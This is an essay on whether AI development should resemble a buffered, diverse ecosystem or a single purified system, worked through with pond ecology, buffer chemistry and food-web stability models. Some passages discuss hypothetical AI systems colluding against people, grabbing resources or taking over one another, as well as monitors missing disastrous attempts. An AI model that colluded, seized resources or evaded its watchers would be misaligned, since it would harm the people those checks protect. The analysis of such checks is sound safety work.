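# Buffered Ecosystems and Purified Systems: An Ecological Argument About How to Develop AI

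## What does the argument say?

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the world should aim for one very reliable AI system or for a large and varied population of systems that restrain one another. One argument for the varied population is an analogy from ecology. The argument is that living systems with many kinds of predator and some slack absorb shocks, while pure and highly concentrated things tend to run out of control, so people should develop powerful technologies such as AI to resemble living systems.

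A pond and a laboratory flask illustrate the contrast. Suppose rain washes fertiliser into the pond and the algae multiply. Water fleas eat algae, so they breed faster, and some weeks later there are enough of them to bring the algae back down. Meanwhile the algae use up the dissolved phosphorus, which slows their growth even where there are no water fleas. The water may stay green for a month, and a large enough dose of fertiliser can overwhelm the water fleas, but after an ordinary bloom the pond returns roughly to its earlier state.

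Suppose a flask of warm, nutrient-rich broth starts with one cell of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In good conditions the cells divide about every twenty minutes, so after *t* hours the flask holds 2^(3*t*) of them, which is 8 after one hour, about 2 million after seven, and more than a billion after ten. Nothing eats them or competes with them. Growth stops when the food runs out or the waste builds up, and then many of the cells die. So the flask has limits too, but none that act early.

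Most of the argument's terms can be applied to the pond. A *buffer* is a reserve that absorbs disturbances, so the system changes little until the reserve runs out. For example, bicarbonate dissolved in pond water can neutralise acid rain for years, but the water turns acid quickly once the bicarbonate is gone. *Negative feedback* is a response that pushes a quantity back when it rises or falls, as grazing does to algae. In the analogy to technology, a *predator* is any agent whose activity limits another's growth or misconduct.

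In a *purified* or *concentrated* system, someone has separated a single active element from whatever normally dilutes or limits it. The flask is such a system. It is also a *monoculture*, a population of near-identical members that share the same weaknesses, so a virus that can infect one cell can infect nearly all of them. The flask ends up with billions of cells, but a large population isn't enough to make a system buffered.

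*Stability* is the tendency to stay near, or return to, a given state. A pond as a whole can be stable while one species in it dies out. People would be members of the system that the argument recommends, so the stability of the whole system would not guarantee that people survive.

### The premises

Four more terms belong to AI. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. A *misaligned* AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A *singleton* is a world in which one decision-making power faces no effective rival, and a *multipolar* world is one in which several powers, human or AI, remain able to resist one another. With these in hand the argument runs:

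1. Buffers, negative feedback and varied predators limit runaway change.
2. Purifying or concentrating something removes those limits.
3. AI development can take either form: many varied systems that limit one another, or one dominant system (or many copies of one) with few outside checks.
4. So the buffered form is the safer way to develop AI.

Ecologists can test the claim about buffers and predators. They have measured feedback in real food webs, and since the 1950s they have debated whether ecosystems with more species are more stable. The claim about purification rests on the history of technology. Refined drugs, concentrated fuels and single-variety crops are natural test cases. Each test would have to determine whether the danger came from purity or from something that accompanied it, such as scale or ease of transport.

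AI development can resemble either a buffered ecosystem or a purified system, but it is harder to tell which it resembles now. A market that looks multipolar because it has dozens of AI products may be closer to a purified system if those products learned from much the same data by much the same methods. Experiments that compare the mistakes of different models provide direct evidence on this question.

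Besides the three lines above it, the conclusion depends on AI systems holding one another back in practice, and on people being safe while they do. The relevant evidence concerns what happens when one agent far outgrows its neighbours, how bystanders fare in a balanced population, and whether AI systems *collude*, that is, cooperate against the people or rules they should serve. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* criticises the usual collusion scenario for simply assuming that all the smart systems will side together against weak humans. It instead examines the conditions under which a superintelligent AI that cared only about itself would still lose by joining in. That seems the right approach, because people can try to build and test such conditions.

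King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) states the conclusion clearly. The researchers argue that perfect alignment between AI and humans is mathematically impossible, so developers should manage misalignment through a diverse ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. But if no sufficiently strong AI can be perfectly aligned, then any strong systems doing the correcting are imperfect too, and the proposal works only to the extent that their faults differ.

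### Where the framing comes from

The pairing of buffered ecosystems with purified systems has no known founding text, but the ideas it combines are older. Jiang (2023), in *(AI)sland Ecologies*, traces the word "ecosystem" to the British scientists Arthur Tansley and Arthur Roy Clapham. Tansley, who wrote about the concept in 1935, saw the universe as many overlapping physical systems, each tending towards a mature state of equilibrium. Steadiness was therefore part of the idea from the start. This is a reason to use the term carefully, because anyone who calls a set of AI systems an ecosystem has partly assumed that it will settle down.

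"Computing Counsel", an imagined version of the year 2045, may be an early statement of the whole argument. It was one of the third-place entries in a worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute discussed the winning entries in its podcast *Imagine A World* (2023), though it does not endorse their ideas as its own. In one episode, the host Guillaume Riesen interviewed one of the three creators of "Computing Counsel", a machine-learning expert introduced as Mark L. The interview contains much of the argument's substance but does not use the words "buffered" or "purified", so it cannot be the source of that framing.

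In this world everyone has several AI advisors. Each advisor is a "parliament" of subsystems that compete for control. Mark L calls this arrangement more biological than governmental, and it is partly inspired by clusters of cells in birds' brains. If an advisor grabs resources it does not need, the others notice, resist and punish it. Every advisor knows this in advance, so it behaves correctly from the start. The AIs also diversify on purpose to avoid becoming copies of one another.

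Something like the purified half of the argument comes up separately in the interview. Mark L describes art so optimised for its viewer that some people cannot look away, and compares it to the foods and drugs that people consume until their health fails. The interview's example of a heavily optimised product is Coca-Cola, which is caffeine, sugar, fizzy water "and not much else". But the interview does not combine the two halves into a case for one way of developing AI over another.

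Riesen also asked what stops one subsystem from winning and taking over. Mark L suggested that a subsystem might tire after exerting itself, as a region of the brain does, and pointed out that the story's AIs run on chips that cannot alter themselves and are hard to copy. Mark L then called this "sort of a hand wave" and admitted to having no good answer for a subsystem that gets a little smarter and co-opts the goals of the rest. The limit on copying matters a lot, because ordinary software can be copied in seconds and so lacks the physical constraint that keeps a cluster of neurons from duplicating itself and filling the skull.

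In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin makes a related proposal to have AI systems compete with and report on one another. A 2026 opinion piece in GeekWire applies the ecosystem comparison to regulation. It argues that inspecting individual organisms does not regulate an ecosystem, so governments should regulate the conditions that determine whether the whole system recovers or collapses. Emmett Shear, the former interim chief executive of OpenAI, also appeals to biology but makes a different argument. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he rejects "systems of control" in favour of "organic alignment", in which AI systems come to care about their local communities. His approach depends on the character of each AI, while the pond argument is supposed to work even if some of the AIs are bad.

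### What would make the analogy a good one

Arguing by analogy means inferring that a cause will produce the same outcome in a new case as it does in a familiar one. The strength of the inference depends on whether the cause does produce the outcome in the familiar case, whether it is present in the new case, and whether anything in the new case would prevent the outcome. Other similarities between the cases don't strengthen the argument. For example, a plastic pond plant looks like a living one but doesn't absorb phosphorus.

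The word "ecosystem" shows how surface likeness can mislead. Technology companies use it for arrangements in which, as Jiang notes, startups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google both for the computers that train their systems and for access to customers. Such an arrangement has many members that interact a lot, but it also has a few suppliers whose failure would hit nearly everyone at once. This is *correlated failure*, in which several safeguards or members fail together because they share a cause.

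So the comparison has to be made one cause at a time. The table below pairs each thing that keeps algae in check in the pond with the matching condition among AI systems.

| In the pond | Among AI systems |
|---|---|
| Grazers live on algae, so they gain by eating them | A system that catches misconduct must gain by exposing it, or at least not lose |
| More algae leads to more grazers | Checking must increase when misconduct does |
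| Algae and grazers mostly die of different things | The checkers must not share the faults of the systems they check |
| Algae grow slowly enough for grazers to catch up | No system may gain strength faster than the others can respond |
| Algae and grazers cannot make a deal | Collusion must cost its members more than it pays |

None of these conditions is absurd, but none is guaranteed. In the pond, they hold because of how algae and water fleas live. Among AI systems, they would hold only if developers, customers or governments arranged it. This difference does not always hurt the argument, because designers can add a check that evolution never produced, though they can also remove one to save money.

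*The Selfish Machine* applies this kind of test to another biological analogy, the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and domineering. Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, if individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. The researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development in a competitive economy will meet all three conditions, and the paper examines whether it will. An article on the same question at Human Progress argues that AI systems are closer to domesticated animals than to wild ones, because people shape them to be cooperative and safe. It also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments.

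That warning complicates the pond argument, which relies on rivalry among AI systems to supply the predators. By the warning's reasoning, rivalry without a breeder in charge could also make the systems ruthless. Both lessons can be drawn from biology, and we can tell which of them carries over to AI only by examining the actual causes.

### The rival picture

Others think the way to make AI safe is to build one system correctly and keep it under control. They consider the pond the wrong model because a single alga is too weak to poison the whole pond quickly, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might do comparable harm. In that case, each additional system is one more that could go wrong. Some of them would also let only a few people or organizations control the most powerful AI.

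A second entry in the contest, "Hall of Mirrors", depicts the containment side of this view. Its world has only one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual tasks. DeepMind holds it in strict quarantine and monitors even people who have only listened to its music. One of the entry's creators, Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the Future of Life Institute's series *Imagine A World* that letting this AGI have more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. He also called the imagined world very unstable "simply because it has even one AGI in it", and said that sooner or later it would need a more permanent solution than confinement. Another episode of the series explores a future with one advanced AI system for the entire planet.

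By contrast, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests, because it coordinates the intelligence of its many members. Any effort to build an aligned singleton could instead go into strengthening that coordination.

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose each AI system has a 1 per cent chance of attempting something disastrous. With one unguarded system, the risk is 1 per cent. With a hundred independent ones, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose three other systems watch each of the hundred, and each watcher misses one attempt in ten. If the misses are independent, all three miss one attempt in a thousand, and the chance that any attempt gets through falls to about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the risk from the single unguarded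 system. If the three watchers always miss the same attempts, the chance is about 9.5 per cent, nearly ten times the single-system risk.

A single system can have watchers too. If the watchers are equally good, one system is always safer than a hundred in this calculation, because there are fewer attempts to catch. The case for many systems therefore has to rest on what the calculation leaves out. It assumes that any successful attempt is fatal, but among many systems of similar strength, the damage that one can do may stay small. It also assumes that watchers are available, but a dominant system might have nothing of comparable ability to watch it except copies of itself, which would share its blind spots.

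## How do buffers, feedback and predators keep a system steady?

The first premise of the ecological argument is that buffers, negative feedback and predators limit runaway change. In simple models, each does so up to a point that can be found with a little mathematics. Most of the examples below use the pond, with invented numbers.

### Buffers

Chemistry offers a clear example of a buffer. Chemists measure acidity by pH, which falls by one each time the concentration of hydrogen ions rises tenfold. A litre of pure water has a pH of 7. If someone adds 0.01 mole of a strong acid (about 6 × 10^21 molecules), nearly every acid molecule releases a hydrogen ion, and nothing in the water takes the ions up. The pH drops to 2, and the water now has 100,000 times as many free hydrogen ions as before.

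Now take a litre that contains 0.1 mole of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and 0.1 mole of acetate, which is acetic acid minus a hydrogen ion. Acetate readily takes hydrogen ions back, so nearly all the added ions end up in new acetic acid. The pH depends on the ratio of the two:

pH = 4.76 + log10(acetate ÷ acetic acid)

At the start the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pH is 4.76. Adding 0.01 mole of strong acid turns 0.01 mole of acetate into acetic acid, which leaves 0.09 mole of acetate and 0.11 mole of acetic acid. The pH is then 4.67, and the free hydrogen ions have increased by only about a fifth. But the protection lasts only as long as the acetate does:

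| Strong acid added (moles) | pH of the water | pH of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 4.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 4.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 4.28 |
| 0.09 | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.11 | 0.96 | 2.0 |

A total of 0.1 mole of strong acid uses up the acetate. The litre then holds 0.2 mole of acetic acid and has a pH of about 2.7. The last 0.01 mole of strong acid lowered the pH more than eight times as much as the first 0.01 mole. Another 0.01 mole lowers the pH to 2.0, the level pure water reached after its first 0.01 mole.

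The water and the buffer start at different pH values, so the table is not quite a fair comparison. An example from the textbook publisher OpenStax is fairer because both solutions start at pH 4.74. Adding a small amount of strong base raises the unbuffered solution to pH 10.99 but the buffered one only to 4.75.

A buffer with ten times as much of both ingredients has the same pH but far more capacity, so the pH alone doesn't show how much reserve is left. Watching the pH change doesn't help much either, because the pH of the buffer in the table has moved by only half a unit when half its acetate is gone. By OpenStax's rule of thumb, a buffer is generally no longer useful once one ingredient falls below about 10 per cent of the other. The buffer in the table reaches that point after about 0.08 mole of added acid.

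Blood has a buffer too, a mixture of carbonic acid and bicarbonate. It holds about twenty times as much bicarbonate as carbonic acid, because the body's metabolism mostly releases acids and bicarbonate neutralises them. When the pH of the blood falls, a person also breathes faster and gets rid of more carbon dioxide, which raises the pH again. A change in pH of 0.4 or more is likely to kill, so the buffer can fail to protect a patient even while plenty of bicarbonate remains.

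### Predators

Unlike acetate, water fleas multiply when there is more for them to absorb. The standard equations for this date from the 1920s. Alfred Lotka published them in a book in 1925, and the Italian mathematician Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, described how he had reached them independently. Let *N* be the algae, in thousands of cells per millilitre, and *P* the water fleas per litre:

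dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = bNP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The algae grow at the rate *r* when there are no water fleas, and the water fleas die off at the rate *m* when there are no algae. Volterra justified the product *NP* by assuming that the two species meet at a rate proportional to both their numbers. The constant *a* measures how much these meetings reduce the algae population, and *b* measures how much they increase the water flea population.

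The populations are in balance when neither is changing. Setting the first equation to zero gives *rN* = *aNP*, so *P* = *r*/*a*. Setting the second to zero gives *N* = *m*/*b*, so the number of algae at balance does not depend on their growth rate, *r*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.5 a day, *a* is 0.01, *b* is 0.005 and *m* is 0.1 a day. The pond then balances at 20,000 algal cells per millilitre and 50 water fleas per litre. If a warm summer doubles *r*, the algae still balance at 20,000 cells per millilitre, and all the extra growth goes to supporting 100 water fleas per litre instead of 50. This is probably the mathematical result that best supports the ecological argument, since a threat that grows faster ends up no larger.

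But in these equations, a disturbed pond cycles around its balance point forever instead of settling back to it. Suppose disease kills nine-tenths of the water fleas while the algae are at 20,000 cells per millilitre. The algae climb to about 207,000. The water fleas then multiply to about 186 per litre and eat the algae down to about 7 cells per millilitre, after which most of the water fleas starve and the cycle repeats. Volterra proved that the averages over a cycle equal the balance numbers whatever the starting point, but a chance event at the low point of a cycle could easily wipe out a real population.

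The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona brought Volterra the problem after studying fish catches landed at Trieste, Fiume and Venice between 1905 and 1923. *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's* (2018) recounts that the share of selachians (sharks and their relatives, which eat other fish) rose in 1915–1920, when the war had reduced fishing. D'Ancona suspected that fishing normally favours the prey, and asked Volterra for a mathematical proof.

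The equations give that result. If fishing removes a fraction *h* of both species each day, the balance becomes *N* = (*m* + *h*)/*b* and *P* = (*r* − *h*)/*a*. In the pond, filtering out both algae and water fleas at a rate of 0.1 a day would double the algae to 40,000 cells and cut the water fleas from 50 to 40. If *h* exceeds *r*, this balance fails and both populations die out.

Volterra reported that the catch statistics agreed with the mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because D'Ancona had described the pattern before Volterra built the model, and the data are market shares from a single wartime episode. Farming provides other evidence for the effect. Farmers who spray a broad insecticide sometimes end up with more of the pest, because the spray also kills the insects that eat it. By analogy, a technology rule that burdens the checkers as heavily as the systems they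 check could help the systems it was meant to restrain.

### Predators that are full

In Volterra's equations, a water flea surrounded by twice as many algae eats twice as many, without limit. Real animals fill up. The ecologist C. S. Holling described this with a formula in which each predator's daily intake is

aN / (1 + ahN)

where *h* is the time it takes to deal with one unit of food. When food is scarce, the intake is close to *aN*, as before. When food is abundant, it levels off at 1/*h*.

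In this example, each water flea can eat at most one million cells a day, and every two million cells eaten produce one new water flea. The table shows the rates per day at three densities of algae, at a moment when the pond has 100 water fleas per litre.

| Algae (cells per ml) | Rate at which each cell risks being eaten | Net growth rate of algae | Net growth rate of water fleas |
|---|---|---|---|
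| 50,000 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| 200,000 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

At 50,000 cells, the water fleas eat algae faster than the algae can divide. The two rates are equal at 100,000 cells. Above that, the algae divide faster than the existing water fleas can eat them, because the water fleas are nearly full and each additional alga lowers the other algae's risk of being eaten. Periodical cicadas in North America survive this way, emerging in such numbers that birds eat their fill and most of the cicadas still live to breed.

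The same predators can control a small outbreak but not a large one. At 200,000 cells the algae are increasing, but the water fleas are increasing faster and will catch up. At a million cells the algae's growth rate is approaching 0.5 a day, while the water flea population can't grow faster than 0.4 a day, because a full water flea can't turn any more food into young. The algae keep pulling ahead until they run out of nutrients.

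### Feedback that arrives late

Ecologists usually describe the other brake on the algae, the shortage of phosphorus, with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here *K* is the carrying capacity, the population that the nutrients can sustain. When *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost unchecked. At *N* = *K*, the bracket is zero and growth stops. A population that starts small and follows this equation rises towards *K* without overshooting it.

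That assumes the brake works instantly. Algae can store phosphorus and go on dividing for a while after the water has run out of it, so today's growth may depend on how crowded the pond was *T* days ago:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − T)/K)

The population now grows past *K*, because the brake depends on an earlier, smaller population. The population keeps rising for *T* days after passing *K*, then falls, and keeps falling for *T* days after it drops back below *K*.

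Whether the swings die out depends on the growth rate times the delay. The population settles if *rT* is below π/2, or about 1.57, and cycles permanently if it is above. To see where this number comes from, let *u* be a small departure from *K*, as a fraction of *K*. Close to *K* the equation simplifies to

du/dt = −r u(t − T)

A swing of constant size can be written as *u* = cos(ω*t*), where ω measures how fast it swings. Substituting this into the equation gives −ω sin(ω*t*) on the left and −*r* cos(ω*t* − ω*T*) on the right. The two sides match if ω = *r* and ω*T* = π/2, so *rT* = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late. With a shorter delay the swings shrink, and with a longer one they grow until they reach a fixed size.

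Take algae with a growth rate of 0.5 a day:

- With a delay of 2 days, *rT* is 1.0. The population overshoots, but each full swing is less than a quarter the size of the one before, and the pond soon settles.
- With a delay of 4 days, *rT* is 2.0. The population never settles. It repeats a cycle of about 18 days in which the peak is roughly forty times the trough.

For these algae, the longest delay that still lets the population settle is about 3.1 days. In general, a population growing at the rate *r* doubles every 0.69/*r* days, so the delay can be at most about 2.3 doubling times. The *E. coli* in the flask double every twenty minutes, so feedback would have to take effect within about 45 minutes.

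Strengthening a late correction makes the swings worse. In the simplified equation, *r* is also the strength of the correction, so a stronger correction with the same delay makes *rT* larger. A regulator who reacts to last year's problem with double the force may do more harm than one who reacts mildly.

Such delays occur in ponds. *The stability of ecosystems* (Roy and Chattopadhyay, 2007) reviews work by the ecologists McCauley and Murdoch on *Daphnia*, a common water flea, and the algae it eats. In data from lakes and ponds, some populations were stable and others went through small cycles about as long as one *Daphnia* generation. McCauley and Murdoch attributed the cycles to the time that young *Daphnia* take to develop.

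### The paradox of enrichment

In theory, enriching a pond can make it less stable, even though more food supports more algae and more grazers. *Paradox of enrichment*, a 1971 paper by the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig, examined six models of a predator and its prey. In every one, increasing the supply of nutrients or energy tended to destroy the steady state. The populations begin to cycle, and with further enrichment the cycles widen until one species or both come close to zero.

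The pond model shows why, if we combine predators that fill up with algae that have a carrying capacity *K* (with no delay this time). The water fleas now need 25,000 cells per millilitre to hold their numbers steady, so that is the balance for the algae however rich the pond is. Suppose the algae rise slightly above it. Two things happen:

- The algae crowd one another more, which slows their growth and pushes them back towards the balance.
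- The water fleas are a little fuller, so each alga is a little safer, which pushes the algae further away from the balance.

In a poor pond where *K* is 100,000 cells, the balance number of algae is a quarter of what the nutrients could sustain. The algae are already short of nutrients, so crowding has the larger effect and the pond returns to balance. In a rich pond where *K* is 400,000, the balance number is a sixteenth of capacity. The algae hardly crowd one another, so fullness has the larger effect and the pond begins to cycle. With these numbers, the pond switches from steady to cycling when *K* reaches 150,000. Adding fertiliser past that point does not change the balance number, but it makes the balance unstable.

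Some experiments have produced the effect. Roy and Chattopadhyay describe one by Veilleux in 1979 with two single-celled organisms, the predator *Didinium* and its prey *Paramecium*. When the medium was poor in nutrients, the two species lived together in steady numbers. With more nutrients their numbers cycled, and with the most nutrients they could not coexist. In an earlier experiment, by Huffaker and colleagues in 1963, extra food for plant-eating mites led both them and their predators, also mites, to die out.

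But most of the experiments in the review did not support the paradox. McCauley and Murdoch kept *Daphnia* and algae in nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor tanks and found similar cycles in both. Kirk fed more algae to rotifers, tiny aquatic animals, and their numbers became steadier. The rotifers produced a substance that poisoned them when they were crowded, which limited their population in a way that Rosenzweig's models did not include. In 1999, however, McCauley and colleagues reported that enriched *Daphnia* tanks could either stay steady or go through large cycles, and that inedible algae and the resting eggs of *Daphnia* made the large cycles milder.

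Roy and Chattopadhyay list several reasons why real communities might avoid the paradox. Inedible algae can act as a buffer by absorbing the extra nutrients. Some prey live where predators can't reach them, and others develop defences when predators become common. Separate patches of habitat can keep a local crash from spreading. They conclude that different mechanisms may combine to keep an enriched system stable, and that distinguishing them will take more fieldwork.

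I think the paradox is real for an isolated predator–prey pair but a poor guide to most ponds. This mildly supports the ecological argument, because several of the things that protect the ponds are buffers and brakes. But the models also show that a predator alone isn't enough to keep a system steady. Their results don't depend on having many kinds of predator either, so whether variety itself adds stability needs separate evidence.

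### What the mechanisms require

A buffer needs spare capacity, and how long that capacity lasts depends on the disturbance. Suppose acid leaks into the acetate buffer at 0.01 mole a day. The 0.1 mole of acetate lasts ten days, and twice as much would last twenty. If the leak instead starts at 0.01 mole a day and doubles daily, the acetate runs out on the fourth day. Doubling the reserve postpones this only to the fifth day, and a tenfold reserve to the seventh. When a disturbance grows exponentially, a reserve is mainly useful for holding it off until a slower response can start.

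That response has to be fast compared with the growth it is meant to stop. The limit of 2.3 doubling times comes from one simple equation, and other systems will have somewhat different limits, but the general point should still apply to them. The same check can work well on a slow-growing population and fail on a fast-growing one.

Predators need a capacity that grows with the threat, and grows fast enough. In the pond, the water fleas' top growth rate was 0.4 a day against 0.5 for the algae, so the fleas could control a bloom only if they caught it early. If the same food produced 40 per cent more young, their top rate would be 0.6 and they would eventually overtake a bloom of any size, though the pond might be in very bad condition for a month first. A fixed number of human inspectors has a top growth rate of zero, so they might catch nearly all the misconduct among a hundred AI agents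 but very little among a million.

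## Are more diverse ecosystems more stable?

Ecologists have long disagreed about whether diversity makes an ecosystem more stable, partly because they measured different things. Some measured the stability of whole communities and others the stability of single species, and diversity can increase one while reducing the other.

### The case for complexity

What happens to the rest of a community when one species becomes unusually common? MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, reasoned that if the species has many predators, the surplus spreads among them and none of them changes much. If it eats many kinds of prey, none of them loses too much. When a species becomes unusually rare, predators with other food can leave it alone and still keep up their own numbers. MacArthur therefore proposed to measure a community's stability by the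 routes that energy can take through its food web:

stability = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the energy that takes route *i*. A single food chain scores 0, and four equally used routes score log 4, or about 1.39. Extra routes add little to the score when one route carries nearly all the energy. If one of the four carries 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the score is only about 0.17.

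MacArthur's result was true by definition, because he required in advance that stability rise with the number of links in the food web and then found a formula that met this requirement. He also noted that narrow diets make animals more efficient, which helps them outcompete others, but leave the whole community with fewer routes for energy.

In his 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, the zoologist Charles Elton argued from field evidence that complex ecosystems are more stable. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) quotes Elton as writing that many enemies and parasites are ready to keep down any species that becomes unusually numerous, "by a complex system of checks and buffers". This is very close to the first premise of the ecological argument about how to develop AI.

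*Foreword to Chapter Eight* (Simberloff and Ricciardi, 2020) reviews Elton's six reasons for thinking that more diverse ecosystems are more stable. Two came from simple systems. In equations with one predator and one prey, the populations fluctuate a lot, and laboratory pairs of predator and prey tend to die out, but neither result shows whether complicated systems are more stable. Elton also observed that invading species had devastated islands more than continents, and that invasions and pest outbreaks happen most often on farmland. But farms have disturbed soil and imported crops that left their natural enemies behind, as well as few species, so it is hard to tell which of these causes the outbreaks. His fifth reason was an apparent lack of outbreaks in tropical forests. He later withdrew it when more data led him to conclude that outbreaks had seemed scarce only because so much of the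 forest was still undisturbed.

The sixth reason was the effect of pesticides that kill a pest's enemies, and here the evidence is better. In some Canadian orchards, DDT and a fungicide led to large increases in pests that were not their targets. In a soil experiment that Elton also described, the insecticide BHC reduced both springtails (tiny insect-like animals) and mites. When the experimenters added DDT to the same plots, the mites decreased further but the springtails soon increased. Laboratory tests showed that DDT did not affect the springtails but poisoned the mites that prey on them. This is good evidence that predators were limiting the springtails, but it does not show that many kinds of predator would do so better than one.

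### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May, who had trained as a physicist, put the claim about complexity into mathematics and got the opposite answer. May imagined a community put together at random, with these properties:

- It has *S* species.
- Any two of them interact with probability *C*, the *connectance*.
- The effect of one species on another is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size of σ (its standard deviation).
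- Each species limits itself. If nothing else affected it, it would return to its normal numbers at a rate of 1.

A large community of this kind is almost certainly stable, in the sense that it returns to balance after a small disturbance, if

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is above 1. A rough way to see why is to count partners. Each species interacts with about *SC* others. Some of them push its numbers up and others push them down, so their effects partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of partners. The community holds together as long as that total is smaller than the self-limitation.

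Suppose σ is 0.2 and *C* is 0.1:

| Species | σ√(*SC*) | Community |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 | stable |
| 250 | 0.2 × √25 = 1.00 | borderline |
| 300 | 0.2 × √30 = 1.10 | unstable |

With 100 species, even the slowest-fading disturbance shrinks at a rate of about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so it halves roughly every two units of time. With 300 species, some disturbances grow at a rate of about 0.10, doubling every seven units, and the community moves away from its current balance. Its populations may begin to cycle, or it may lose some species and the rest may stabilize.

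Jacquet et al. (2016) give the criterion for any level of self-limitation by replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with that level. Because of the square root, doubling the self-limitation or halving the interaction strength lets the community hold four times as many species.

In this formula, stability depends on the number of partners each species has, *SC*, and how strongly they interact. The number of species has no separate effect. If the community grows from 100 species to 300 but each still has only ten partners, *C* falls to 0.033 and the left-hand side stays at 0.63. May also pointed out the value of separate compartments. In simulations of twelve species with 15 per cent connectance, almost no community was stable. When the same number of links was confined to three separate groups of four species, 35 per cent were stable.

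May showed that diversity alone does not make a community stable, which moved the burden of proof to anyone who says it does. He did not prove that diverse ecosystems are unstable. Rainforests and coral reefs have many species and persist, which the Allesina Lab notes is difficult to reconcile with May's criterion. Real communities must therefore differ from his random ones in some way that makes them more stable.

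### How real food webs differ

One difference is that May drew the effect of species A on species B at random, independently of the effect of B on A. In a predator–prey pair, the two effects have opposite signs: more algae means more water fleas, and more water fleas means fewer algae. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's mathematics to such pairs in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* and found that predator–prey links make a community more stable, while competition and mutualism (in which two species help each other) make it less stable.

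Predator–prey links provide negative feedback, while mutualism and competition amplify changes. When one of two mutualists increases, its partner increases too, which increases the first further. A competitor that becomes more abundant suppresses its rival and so faces less competition.

The size of the effect is striking. If the interaction strengths follow a bell curve, making every link a predator–prey link multiplies the left-hand side of May's formula by 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. An even mixture of competition and mutualism multiplies it by 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64. With σ at 0.2 and *C* at 0.1, the limits are:

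| Kind of link | Most species the community can hold |
|---|---|
| Even mixture of competition and mutualism | about 93 |
| Random | 250 |
| Predator–prey | about 1,900 |

This supports the ecological argument's emphasis on predators. It also means that competitors can't replace predators, because in this model species that only compete for the same resource make the whole community less stable.

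A second difference is that most links in real food webs are weak. McCann (2000) reviews models in which weak links dampen the population swings that strong links cause. Suppose water fleas mostly eat a soft alga but sometimes eat a tough one, and the two algae compete. When there are many water fleas, the soft alga declines and the tough alga spreads into the space. The water fleas then spend more time eating the tough alga, so they eat less of the soft one when it is scarce. Its numbers don't fall as low, and the water fleas' numbers swing less in response.

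Allesina and Tang, by contrast, found that predator–prey networks were less likely to be stable when weak interactions greatly outnumbered strong ones, and also when the networks had a realistic food-web structure. Part of the conflict probably comes from what the modellers hold fixed. If σ stays the same, a large number of weak links has to come with a few very strong ones, which destabilise the community. If every link becomes weaker, σ falls and the community becomes more stable under any of the formulas. McCann's models also include predators that fill up and populations that swing widely, whereas Allesina and Tang studied small disturbances near equilibrium. It seems safe to say that weak links can protect a community, but their number alone does not show that they do.

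Real communities also have a history. In May's model, species meet for the first time with interactions of random strength, while the species in a rainforest are the ones left after many others died out or failed to establish themselves. McCann describes simulations of this process by Kokkoris and colleagues. The larger communities that lasted ended up with weaker interactions on average, and communities with weaker interactions resisted invaders better. If natural communities become stable this way, their stability is not a reason to expect a newly assembled collection of varied members to be stable.

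### Thirty years of grassland

The best-known field evidence comes from Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where the ecologist David Tilman began a long-term study of grassland plots in 1982. The 207 plots, spread across four fields, received different amounts of nitrogen, which changed the number of plant species in each. In 1987–88 the area had its worst drought in fifty years. Tilman and Downing (1994), in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, found that plots with more species before the drought resisted it better. The relationship was curved, so losing one species reduced resistance more in a plot with few species than in one with many.

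The drought also showed that an ecosystem's plant mass can recover faster than its number of species. In 46 permanent plots at the site, the drought cut the living plant mass above ground by 47 per cent on average and the number of species by 37 per cent. Over the next two years the plant mass returned to more normal levels, but the number of species showed no significant recovery, which measuring plant mass alone would have missed.

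Because the nitrogen had also changed the plots in other ways, critics argued that something other than diversity might explain the result. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, reported that the effect remained after statistically controlling for up to 20 other variables, but accepted that a study that doesn't directly control diversity will always be open to other explanations.

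A second experiment at Cedar Creek did control diversity directly. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) describes 168 plots, each 9 metres square, that the researchers sowed with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species. They picked the species for each plot at random from a pool of 18, so that plots with many species did not systematically contain different plants from plots with few. Every August from 1996 to 2005 they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. They measured stability as the average plant mass divided by its standard deviation over the years, after removing any long-term trend.

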